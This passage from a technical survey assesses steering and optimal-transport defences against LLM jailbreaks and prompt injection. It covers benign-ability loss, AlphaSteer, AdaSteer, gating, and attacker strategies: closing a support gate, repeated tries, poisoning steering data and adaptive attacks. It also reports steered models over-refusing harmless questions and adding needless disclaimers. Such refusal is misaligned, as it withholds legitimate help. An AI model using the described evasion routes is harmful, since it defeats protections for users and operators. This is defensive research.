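Two other methods use optimal transport for safety, but neither steers a language model by mapping its hidden states. GuardAlign detects unsafe regions in images. A detector can use the transport cost as a measure of similarity to unsafe content, so it doesn't need a map that preserves the meaning of what it moves. Safety Optimal Transport is meant to protect a model's safety during fine-tuning, which could weaken its refusals. It acts before the model is in use rather than on each input as the model runs. Success in either task would therefore be little evidence that a map over hidden states can stop a jailbreak.

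Steering methods that don't use transport maps, such as Jailbreak Antidote and TERM, have faced more direct tests. *BarrierSteer* (2026) tests another such defence against ten attacks. There appears to be no published test of this kind for transport maps in which the attacker knows about the map and adapts the prompts to it.

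## When do benign inputs keep the model's full ability?

A map can reduce a model's ability on a benign input only by moving the input's hidden states. The damage depends on how far the states move and how strongly the later layers respond to the movement. Optimal transport limits how far the states move, but only for the inputs the map was fitted on.

### What a low transport cost guarantees

Let $g(x)$ be something the later layers compute from a hidden state $x$, such as the probability of a correct answer. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the state moves. If the map $T$ moves states by an average distance $C$, then

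$$\mathbb{E}\,|g(T(X))-g(X)| \;\le\; K\,\mathbb{E}\|T(X)-X\| \;=\; KC.$$

In the earlier example with five harmful prompts, the optimal map moved a coordinate by 4 units on average. With $K = 0.01$, the probability of a correct answer would change by at most 4 percentage points on average. Among maps that produce the same destination distribution, the one with the smallest average movement has the lowest bound on this change.

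Like the earlier bound on harm, this bound covers only the average. If nine out of ten inputs stay where they are and the tenth moves 40 units, the average distance is still 4, but the model could score 40 points lower on the tenth input.

$K$ can also be very large. If each of 20 later layers can stretch a difference between two states by a factor of 1.5, together they can stretch it by about 3,300. Real inputs may rarely come close to this worst case, but the true constant is hard to compute for a large network. Once $KC$ exceeds 1, the bound on a probability is useless.

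A further limit, more important for a defence, is that the map minimises transport cost only over the starting distribution, which here consists of harmful prompts, so nothing penalises moving benign ones. The straight line fitted to the five harmful values was $T(x) = 0.40x + 6.41$. It moves those values by 4 units on average, but it moves a benign prompt with a value of 50 by about 24 units, to about 26.

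For an affine map $T(x) = Wx + b$, the distance moved changes by at most $\|W-I\|$ per unit of $x$, where $\|W-I\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W-I$ stretches any vector. The average distance that benign inputs move is therefore at most

$$C + \|W-I\|\;W_1(\text{harmful},\text{benign}).$$

The second term can be large when benign inputs lie far from the harmful ones and $W$ differs a lot from the identity.

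### A mean shift moves every input by its full length

In a mean shift, $W = I$ and the second term vanishes. Every state then moves by exactly $m_{\text{dest}} - m_{\text{start}}$, whether the input is harmful, like a request for a bomb recipe, or benign, like a question about fractions.

If such a shift works as a defence, the bound can't rule out a large effect on benign inputs. If a shift of length $L$ raises the refusal probability of even one harmful request from 10% to 90%, then $K$ must be at least $0.8/L$. A benign request also moves by $L$, so the bound allows its refusal probability to change by 80 percentage points or more. The bound could fall to 8 points only if benign requests moved at most a tenth as far as that harmful one.

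Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of adding the same refusal vector to every hidden state. The vector is the difference between the average states of harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked all the jailbreaks in the test. But on XSTest, an over-refusal test with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share that the model fully answered fell from 92.4% to 4%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of these questions, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 96% to 1%.

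### Truthfulness steering and lost mathematics

To test how steering affects unrelated tasks, Dalili and colleagues fitted each method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often draw false answers based on popular misconceptions. The steering was meant to increase the share of TruthfulQA answers that are both truthful and informative. They then ran the steered models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without the simple nearest-neighbour gate, which weakens steering on prompts far from the undesired samples.

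| Method | Intended effect, no gate | GSM8K, no gate | MMLU, no gate | Intended effect, gate | GSM8K, gate | MMLU, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | – | – | – |
| Mean shift | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 | 58.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |

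(ODESteer moves states in several steps along a direction that it recomputes at each step.)

Without a gate, every method cut the model's accuracy in mathematics by more than half. COBRAS had the largest intended effect, but the model solved almost no problems with it, even though it sets a direction and step length for each state. Adapting to the input is therefore not enough to protect ability if the method still moves inputs that don't need to be moved.

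The gate brought all four methods to within 1.4 points of the unsteered model on GSM8K and fully restored their MMLU scores. It reduced the intended effect by 1.8 to 4.5 points, or 9% to 22% of each method's gain. COBRAS's own support gate did slightly better than the simple gate, with an intended effect of 64.8% and a GSM8K score of 48.6%.

### What closes the gate

The gated scores are close to the unsteered ones because the gate turns steering almost completely off. With one setting of the support gate in Llama, the average step was 7% of its full length on GSM8K prompts and zero on MMLU prompts, compared with 85% on TruthfulQA. These results are good evidence that the gate can distinguish between the tasks, but they don't show that COBRAS is harmless to the inputs it does move.

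The prompts also differ in format. Each GSM8K and MMLU prompt begins with five solved examples, which the TruthfulQA prompts lack. Dalili and colleagues point out that the gate's success on these tests reflects the format as well as the task.

A harder case is Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions for which they used the same instruction as for TruthfulQA. The average step was 50% of full length on Natural Questions and 31% on TriviaQA in Llama, and 16% and 25% in Mistral-7B. Some accuracy was lost where the gate stayed partly open. The coverage setting determines how unusual a prompt must be before the gate starts to close. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 in Llama had these effects:

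| Coverage | Intended effect | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 67.1 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.6 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 86.6 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.7 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 86.8 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| 0.8 | 65.4 | 62.9 | 86.0 | 48.1 | 61.6 |
| 0.9 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 84.5 | 43.6 | 61.6 |

Mistral lost at most 1.9 points on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on all four unrelated tests matched the unsteered model's to the first decimal at every setting, probably because the gate stayed shut on nearly all those prompts. The two factual tests only measure whether the model ranks a correct answer above a supplied wrong one, so they may not detect damage to answers that the model writes itself.

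Gating would be harder in a defence against harmful inputs, because harmful and benign chat requests often have the same format, usually a short message in the same chat template. The COBRAS experiments also included no benign requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest. A support gate probably can't protect such requests.

The nearest-neighbour gate is also sensitive to its reference radius, which is normally the 98th percentile of the distances between the undesired samples and their neighbours. Raising it to the 99.5th percentile in Llama increased the intended effect from 65.5% to 69.2% but cut the GSM8K score from 47.5% to 11.6%. The samples are states of questions with answers, but the gate measures the state of a question alone. As a result, the typical TruthfulQA question already lies at the 96th percentile and the typical GSM8K question at the 99.2nd, so the radius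 has to fall in the narrow range between these two values.

The best setting for the gate also differs between models. In Mistral, the intended effect was 36.9% with no steering and only 42.7% with the gate at the 98th percentile. Moving the gate to the 99.5th percentile raised the effect to 59.5% without hurting the model's performance in mathematics. Developers would have to calibrate the gate for each model, ideally on prompts in the format that users send.

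### AlphaSteer: leave the directions of benign prompts alone

AlphaSteer protects benign inputs without a gate. It changes a state $h$ to $h + \lambda\Delta h$, where the matrix $\Delta$ should map benign states to zero and malicious ones to a refusal vector $r$. Sheng and colleagues build the requirement for benign states into the form of $\Delta$.

Let the columns of $H_b$ be the hidden states of many benign prompts. The requirement is $\Delta H_b = 0$, so each row of $\Delta$ must be perpendicular to every benign state. The vectors with this property form the null space of $H_b$ (strictly, its left null space). To find them, one computes the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$. If $u$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

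$$\|H_b^\top u\|^2 = u^\top H_b H_b^\top u = 0,$$

so $u$ is perpendicular to every benign state. Collect these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and let $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$. Multiplying a state by $P$ removes everything along the directions that benign states use. If $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, then

$$\Delta H_b = \tilde\Delta\,\hat U\,(\hat U^\top H_b) = 0$$

for any choice of $\tilde\Delta$. This leaves $\tilde\Delta$ free for the second requirement. With malicious states as the columns of $H_m$ and copies of $r$ as the columns of $R$, AlphaSteer minimises

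$$\|\tilde\Delta P H_m - R\|^2 + \alpha\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2,$$

where the second term discourages overfitting. The solution is

$$\tilde\Delta = R H_m^\top P\,\big(P H_m H_m^\top P + \alpha P\big)^+,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. A benign state whose second coordinate was 0.1 instead of 0 would receive a twentieth of the refusal vector.

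Real benign states resemble that last case. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, and the states of so many prompts generally span all of the roughly 4,000 dimensions. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, so restricting $\Delta$ to the exact null space would make it zero. AlphaSteer instead treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero, typically 60% of them. Benign states have small components along the corresponding directions, so AlphaSteer still moves them a little.

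A mean shift can't meet this constraint because it adds the same vector to every hidden state $x$. An affine transport map could, if it had no constant term and were restricted to the form $T(x) = x + APx$. Matching the target distribution would then depend entirely on the matrix $A$. There appears to be no published test of such a map.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven kinds of jailbreak and on four measures of ordinary ability. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers to general instructions with the unsteered model's, so 50% means no change. MATH contains competition maths problems. All figures are percentages.

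| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks blocked | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 45 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed refusal vector | 100 | 4.0 | 10.4 | 37 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 92 | 91.2 | 48.1 | 46 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21 | 97.2 | 50.0 | 67 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal vector | 100 | 71.6 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
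| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97 | 95.6 | 48.1 | 65 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 44 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fixed refusal vector | 99 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79.2 | 48.5 | 43 | 79 |

AlphaSteer protected the model nearly as well as the fixed vector did, with only a small fraction of the loss of ability on benign inputs. The drops on XSTest were three, four and seven questions out of 250. Each mathematics score comes from only 100 problems, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

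The benign data included 900 mathematics problems, which could explain why the model kept its mathematical ability. To check this, Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the data and refitted the matrix. Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 95% to 91%, and no other score fell by more than a point. Their measure of how well the benign data cover the states of mathematics problems fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, so the other benign prompts covered most of the directions in those states. The benign data might cover inputs in a rare language or an unusual encoding less well, and AlphaSteer would then move their states further.

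When Sheng and colleagues replaced the matrix in Llama with a more flexible function, a two-layer neural network, it blocked slightly more jailbreaks (93%), but the share of XSTest questions answered fell to 63.6%. They suspect overfitting. The same could happen to flexible transport maps, whose outputs are less constrained on inputs between and beyond the fitted samples.

### AdaSteer: two pushes of varying strength

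Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, let the strength of steering depend on the input. Their method adds two vectors, one that encourages refusal and one that encourages compliance:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r(h)\,v_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda_c(h)\,v_{\text{comply}}.$$

The strength of each push is a linear function of the hidden state's position along a direction. States further on the compliant side of the refusal direction get a stronger push towards refusal. States that look more benign get a stronger push towards compliance, which can cancel the push towards refusal.

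On three chat models, the average share of jailbreaks blocked rose from less than 45% to between 86% and 92%, while AlpacaEval scores stayed between 48% and 50%. The share of harmless questions answered, averaged over XSTest and a similar test, rose from 94% to 98% for Llama and from 86% to 93% for Gemma, but fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen. A defence can therefore reduce over-refusal when it also pushes benign inputs towards an answer.

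This benefit may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. AdaSteer caused heavy over-refusal in multilingual tests by Aziz and colleagues, possibly because a linear rule fitted on one set of prompts gives the wrong steering strengths for prompts unlike those.

### Is MMLU the right measure?

MMLU scores can greatly understate how much steering reduces a model's ability. In Llama, the ungated mean shift lowered the MMLU score by 1.8 points and the GSM8K score by 32.9. Answer length may explain the difference, because an MMLU answer is a single letter, while a worked GSM8K solution can take a hundred tokens, and the map acts on every one. If steering spoiled 1% of tokens at random and each spoiled token ruined the solution, only 37% of 100-token solutions would be unaffected. This explanation is untested, but the small MMLU losses measured for Activation Transport don't rule out larger losses on tasks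 with long answers.

Adding more tests helps only if they cover different kinds of failure. With CAST, the conditional steering method mentioned earlier, Llama still answered 90% of XSTest questions in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but all three models scored 0% on both mathematics sets. CAST steers a model towards refusal when the similarity between its state and a learned vector falls below a threshold, as it did for most mathematics problems. A test of over-refusal on sensitive questions alone would have missed this. With the fixed refusal vector, Llama still solved 65% of GSM8K problems but refused nearly every XSTest question.

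A model can also keep its knowledge but answer benign questions less readily. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed measuring hedging, the share of replies to benign questions that contain needless disclaimers. It reported that a fixed steering vector increased hedging in one model without changing its MMLU score, but Mitra added a note in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported. The measure is still sensible, but the effect of steering on hedging needs to be retested.

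The experiments of Dalili and colleagues provide better evidence of a similar loss. An evasive reply can't be false, so a model can become more truthful by saying less. SphericalSteer raised the share of truthful answers in Llama from 45% to 87%, but the share of informative ones fell from 98% to 76%. When COBRAS ran with the support gate on but without the component that weakens its push on states already pointing in the desired direction, the share of informative answers to ordinary questions fell from 88% to 52%. This loss barely showed in the tests of ability, where MMLU accuracy did not change and GSM8K accuracy fell by less than a point.

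### The same push has different effects

The effect on individual inputs can also differ widely from the average score. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effect of a steering vector varies a lot from one input to the next. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made steering unreliable.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reason. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each set, they computed a mean shift in Llama-2-7B-chat from 250 examples, applied it to 500 other questions, and measured how much it raised the model's score for the desired answer relative to the other.

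On average the shift had the intended effect, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. Every state gets the same shift, so whether it makes the desired answer more or less likely must depend on the input. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that often pointed in quite different directions, but none was clearly more reliable than the others.

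How well the individual examples agree was one of two properties of the data that predicted how reliable a shift would be. Suppose that moving from the undesired to the desired answer changes a coordinate by +2 in seven examples and by −2 in the other three. The average change is +0.8, which is the wrong direction for those three.

The other property is how well the shift's direction separates the two kinds of state. Braun and colleagues measure this with the discriminability index, which in its usual form is

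$$d' = \frac{|m_1-m_0|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2)/2}},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the means of the two groups along the direction and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are their standard deviations. If the means are −1 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $d' = 4$, and a cutoff halfway between the means misplaces about 2% of Gaussian states. If the standard deviations are 2, then $d' = 1$ and the cutoff misplaces 31%.

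*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that a constant shift is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. Transport maps that vary with the input might be more reliable, but the 2025 paper leaves open whether its results apply even to affine maps with a full matrix. The evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. If the pattern holds for refusal, a shift that leaves the average refusal rate on benign requests unchanged could still make the model much more likely to refuse some of them.

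### Conditions for keeping ability

The model keeps its full ability on a benign input if the map leaves the input's hidden states unchanged at every token. If the map changes any of them, the model still does so only if its later layers are insensitive to that particular change, and only the model's output can show whether they are.

Defenders can check the first condition without knowing $K$ by running benign prompts through the map and comparing how far their hidden states move with how far those of harmful prompts move. The benign set should include sensitive questions, long tasks and prompts in rare languages, all formatted as users send them, because the reference data for the gates and AlphaSteer limit how well these methods protect inputs.

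The second condition requires a separate test of the benign inputs whose hidden states the map changes. Suppose a gate applies the map to 5% of benign requests, and accuracy on those requests falls by 32.9 points, as it did on GSM8K under the mean shift. Average accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points, which could be mistaken for random variation in a test with a few hundred prompts. Scoring the affected 5% separately would reveal the full loss.

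## When can an attacker defeat the map?

Transport theory offers no guarantees for inputs that an attacker chooses. Nobody appears to have tested a transport map against attackers who know about it, so the evidence comes from mathematics and from tests of related defences.

### Three levels of access

An attacker with query access can send prompts and read replies but can't see inside the model. The usual workaround, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, is to develop the attack on a stand-in model and then use it on the real target. Such attacks often work on the target too. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, report that 36% of the attacks in their transfer test worked on an undefended Mistral-7B.

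At the next level, the attacker also knows that a map is in use, how the developer fitted it, and perhaps its exact parameters.

At the highest level of access, the attacker has the weights and can run a private copy of the model with the map deleted. If the developer has merged the map into the weights, the attacker can reverse the merge, or download the original model if it is public. A map therefore can't protect a model from people who run it themselves, but it can still protect a copy on someone else's server, even if the attacker has the same weights to practise on.

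How well a defence works can depend on the attacker's access to the model. AnchorRep retrains a model so that its hidden states for harmful prompts no longer resemble those of another model. After this retraining, at most 1.1% of attacks transferred from other models succeeded on any of the five models tested. When Wertheizer and colleagues attacked the defended models with full access to the weights, the defence lowered success rates in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model. But attacks that change the vectors entering the model, rather than the text, still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. Schwinn and Geisler had found in 2024 that such attacks get around defences based on hidden states.

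### A good average can hide the input that works

Suppose a map puts 999 of every 1,000 harmful states exactly where they belong and leaves the other one 50 units away. The moved distribution is then within 0.05 of its destination in $W_1$ and within about 1.6 in $W_2$. That looks like an excellent fit, but an attacker needs only one prompt whose hidden state the map misplaces in this way.

The distance that suits this problem is $W_\infty$, the farthest that any of the probability has to move under the best coupling:

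$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\|x-y\|.$$

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that an attacker who can move every state by up to $\varepsilon$ can do exactly as much damage as one who can replace each class's distribution with any other within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are never larger than $W_\infty$ and can be far smaller, so a small value of either does not protect against such an attacker.

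An attacker could also defeat a perfectly fitted map. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from the observation that if an attacker can make examples from two classes indistinguishable, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. In the earlier five-number example, the harmful prompts had values of 0, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the harmless ones 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. An attacker who can move a value by 4 can turn 2, 3 and 5 into 6, 7 and 8, and the 10 already matches. Any rule that reads only this number then makes at least four mistakes on the ten prompts. A map can't separate the matching prompts, because it sends equal values to the same output.

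An average distance can still support a guarantee if the defence also works in a whole region around most inputs. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives the bound

$$\text{Risk}_{\text{use}} \;\le\; \text{Risk}_R + \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

$\text{Risk}_R$ is the probability that something within distance $R$ of an input defeats the defence, and $\mu$ is an upper limit on the average distance between the original distribution and the one in use. At most a share $\mu/R$ of the probability can move farther than $R$, so the failure rate in use is at most $\text{Risk}_R + \mu/R$. If $\text{Risk}_R$ is 2%, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 10, that limit is 7%. But an attacker can search for the prompts that defeat the defence.

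A limit on distance also fits language less well than images. An altered image usually has to look like the original, but a jailbreak can replace every word of a request as long as the reply is still useful to the attacker.

### A hundred tries

If a defence misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-0.99^n$. This is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

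Repeated attempts at the same request usually aren't independent. A 1% miss rate could mean that every request gets through on 1% of attempts, or that 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a blocked request won't help the attacker.

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, provides some data. CounterSteer defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads for someone else, such as an email. It subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden states of all text that the model retrieves through its tools, so it is a relative of the mean shift. Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 cases, for two types of attack:

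| Attack | Attempts that succeeded | Cases with at least one success | Cases expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool hijacking: the model takes an action the user never requested | 0.7% | 3 of 18 | 2.8 |
| Parameter manipulation: the model changes a detail of a requested action | 30.3% | 13 of 18 | 18.0 |

The tool hijacking result is close to what we would expect if each wording succeeded or failed independently. For parameter manipulation, all 24 wordings failed on five cases, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

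### The gap behind the support gate

The support gate in COBRAS switches the map off for the least familiar prompts, so an attacker who finds such a prompt only has to overcome the model's own safety training. Dalili and colleagues designed the gate for benign inputs and do not report testing it against attacks.

Suppose the model blocks 40% of jailbreaks by itself and 90% with the map fully on. If attackers learn to write prompts that close the gate 70% of the time, and these prompts are otherwise no easier to block, the defence stops $0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 40 = 55\%$ of them. Opening the gate wider would cover more attacks, but it would also move more of the benign inputs. Sending unfamiliar prompts to a separate check may be better than letting them through unsteered, although people with unusual but benign requests would then be checked more often.

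CounterSteer avoids this problem because it has no gate and acts on all retrieved text. The five models Russinovich tested with it kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary agent tasks. But a fixed vector can also be less effective on wording unlike the data it was fitted on. Russinovich fitted the vector on injected instructions, many of which claimed authority. Among parameter-manipulation attacks, it cut the success of those that claimed authority by 65% to 79%, but the success of plainly worded ones by only 34%.

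### Maps that lose no information

An affine map whose matrix $W$ has full rank can be reversed:

$$x = W^{-1}\big(T(x)-b\big).$$

The moved state therefore contains all the information in the original, including the harmful request. If the map works, it is because the later layers process the new position differently. But each position that would lead the model to comply has exactly one starting state that maps to it.

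Suppose the later layers refuse whenever a score exceeds 5, and known jailbreaks score 2. A shift of 6 raises them to 8, and the model refuses. But a prompt that scores −2 is raised only to 4 and gets an answer. The shift moves the range of scores that get an answer down by 6 units without narrowing it. Text can produce only some of the possible hidden states, so whether someone can write a harmful request that scores −2 is an empirical question.

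If $T$ erases the component of a state $x$ along a direction $s$, then $T(x+ts) = T(x)$ for every number $t$, so an attacker gains nothing by changing that component. However, every prompt loses the information in that component, including any harm signal it carries. The attacker can still use every other direction and the states of any tokens that the defence does not change.

### Small changes that the map makes larger

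An affine map can multiply the size of an attacker's change to a hidden state by up to $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the map's matrix $W$ stretches any vector. In the earlier Gaussian example, $\|W\|$ was 4.36.

Optimal maps that aren't affine can even be discontinuous. *OTAD* (Gai, Wang and Zhang, 2024) summarises the theory for squared distance. Discontinuities can occur when the destination region isn't convex, meaning that it doesn't contain the whole line segment between every two of its points. If the region is convex and both distributions have well-behaved densities, the map stretches nearby states by a limited amount.

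For example, let the starting states be uniform on $(-1, 1)$ and the destination uniform on the two intervals $(-11, -10)$ and $(10, 11)$. The optimal map subtracts 10 from negative states and adds 10 to positive ones, so states at −0.01 and 0.01 land about 20 units apart. A defence could have a destination like this if different harmful requests call for different safe replies. The jump is dangerous if a request gets a harmful reply on one side of it, because an attacker could then move the request to that side with a tiny change.

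### Contaminated fitting data

Developers may fit maps on public collections of prompts or on logged traffic, and outsiders may be able to influence the map through either. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured how corrupted data affects mean shifts in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They computed shifts for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, from 800 pairs of answers each, corrupted some of the pairs, and tested the shifts on 200 other questions. Steering mostly still worked when 10% to 20% of the data was corrupted, but more corruption could severely weaken it.

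The type of corruption matters as well. If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs has swapped labels, the shift becomes on average

$$(1-2\varepsilon)(m_{\text{dest}}-m_{\text{start}}).$$

With 20% of labels swapped, the learned shift keeps its direction and 60% of its length, so the developer can compensate by raising the strength. An attacker does more damage by inserting examples of another behaviour. If these make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the learned shift is $(1-\varepsilon)v + \varepsilon v'$, where $v$ is the correct shift and $v'$ is the shift for the other behaviour. This points in a different direction from $v$ and can also introduce the other behaviour. In the experiments of Anderson and colleagues, this type of corruption had the strongest effect.

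A robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data, could often undo most of the damage from planted examples. It was less reliable when the two behaviours had similar shifts, because the planted examples were then hard to distinguish from the real ones.

These tests didn't include transport maps, which may be more fragile because many of them also estimate spread. In the five-number example, changing one harmful value from 0 to −40 reduces the slope of the fitted line from 0.40 to 0.06. The map then sends all five original harmful values to between 8.2 and 8.9, which erases most of the differences between the prompts.

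A badly balanced dataset can do similar harm without any attacker. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. A variant of the mean shift scored 0.306 on this data, compared with 0.565 on balanced data, and its vector pointed mostly along the topic direction. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583. A map fitted mainly on malware requests might likewise learn to move any prompt about software.

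### The best case for the defence

Steering may protect a model even when the attacker knows the vector. In one of Russinovich's tests, the attacker rebuilt the CounterSteer vector from the published method and the same fitting data, and the copy had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original. None of 12 attacks developed with the copy succeeded, compared with 5 of 12 on the undefended model. In another test, the attacker had the exact vector and its strength, and 2 of 52 attacks succeeded. A map with a gate may need to be kept secret, since an attacker who knows the gate can look for prompts that close it.

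Query limits make repeated tries harder. If a provider suspends accounts after three blocked attempts, an attacker facing a 1% miss rate has about a 3% chance of success per account. The attacker would need about 34 accounts instead of one to reach the 63% chance.

A second detector can help more. If it misses 10% of attacks and its mistakes are independent of the map's, the combined miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. Its mistakes are more likely to be independent if it reads the finished reply instead of the hidden states. Detectors can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. With one text filter that Russinovich tested on GLM-4.5-Air, none of 180 attacks succeeded, but the model lost 42% of its performance on ordinary tasks.

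The strongest guarantee would be a margin, a distance that a hidden state must move before the decision can change. Suppose the model refuses when a score exceeds 5, and the map moves a harmful state to a point where the score is 8. If the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the moved state has to travel at least $3/0.5 = 6$ units before the model complies. The original state has to travel at least $6/\|W\|$ units:

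| Map | $\lVert W\rVert$ | Guaranteed margin before the map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 1 | 6 units |
| Gaussian map from the earlier example | 4.36 | 1.4 units |
| Straight line with a slope of 0.40 | 0.40 | 15 units |

Within this distance, the guarantee covers every change to the state, including those that nobody has thought of. However, the limit of 0.5 is optimistic. If the score could change by 3,300 per unit, the stretch factor in the earlier example of 20 layers, the margin for a mean shift would be less than a thousandth of a unit. The margin also applies to hidden states, while attackers change text. A developer would therefore need to know how far rewriting a request can move the state, and there is no obvious maximum.

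### What happened with image classifiers

Attackers can similarly fool image classifiers by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. Gai and colleagues' defence, OTAD, trains a network to approximate an optimal transport map from images to features, but they note that this network can still be vulnerable to small changes. For a new image, OTAD therefore finds similar training images and computes a feature consistent with a smooth map through those examples, rather than using the network's output directly. OTAD outperformed other robust models on several datasets, but it needed this added smoothness as well as optimal transport.

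Purification is closer to the idea of a map that neutralises inputs. A generative model replaces each image with a similar clean one before classification. This can work against unfamiliar attacks, but attackers who target the purifier and classifier as one system can design changes that survive purification. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built an attack tailored to their own purifier and report that the defence held up well. Against one strong standard attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the defence beat earlier methods by up to 18.7 percentage points.

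Language models have a similar history: Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that adaptive attacks overturned most of the defences they tested.

### Activation Consistency Training

Purification tries to recover the clean image behind an altered one. A jailbreak has no harmless original, but it often disguises a plain request that the model would refuse. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) teaches a model to treat the disguised request like the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied it to five models that reason before they answer.

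They fine-tune a small adapter to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_{\text{new}}(\text{disguised})_{\ell,t}-h_{\text{old}}(\text{plain})_{\ell,t}\big\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ runs over all layers and $t$ over the last few tokens before the reply. These are formatting tokens, usually about six, that are the same for both prompts. The training used about 100 pairs of harmful requests per model, plus 100 benign prompts to keep ordinary behaviour unchanged. Because each disguised request has a known plain version, the method doesn't have to guess which states belong together, as a transport map does.

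Shah and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. For jailbreaks, the attacker made about 1,800 practice attempts in total on 15 harmful requests. In the final test it had 40 attempts per request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. They also trained attackers for prompt injection, with eight attempts per example. The table compares ACT with output training, which teaches the model to give the same reply to the disguised prompt as to the plain one. The figures are percentages of requests or examples broken.

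| Model | Jailbreaks, no defence | Jailbreaks, ACT | Jailbreaks, output training | Injections, ACT | Injections, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 59 | 94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 63 | 81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 96 | 98 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 50 | 43 |

(A second set of results in the paper gives 100% for injections against Gemma under both defences.)

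The jailbreak results are impressive for so little training data, although MMLU scores fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points. The injection results are much worse, and could not have been predicted from fixed attacks. On the same benchmark, fixed injections succeeded against Qwen3-8B 0.7% of the time with ACT and 2.5% with output training. Eight independent attempts at those rates would break about 5% and 18% of examples, but the trained attackers broke 59% and 94%.

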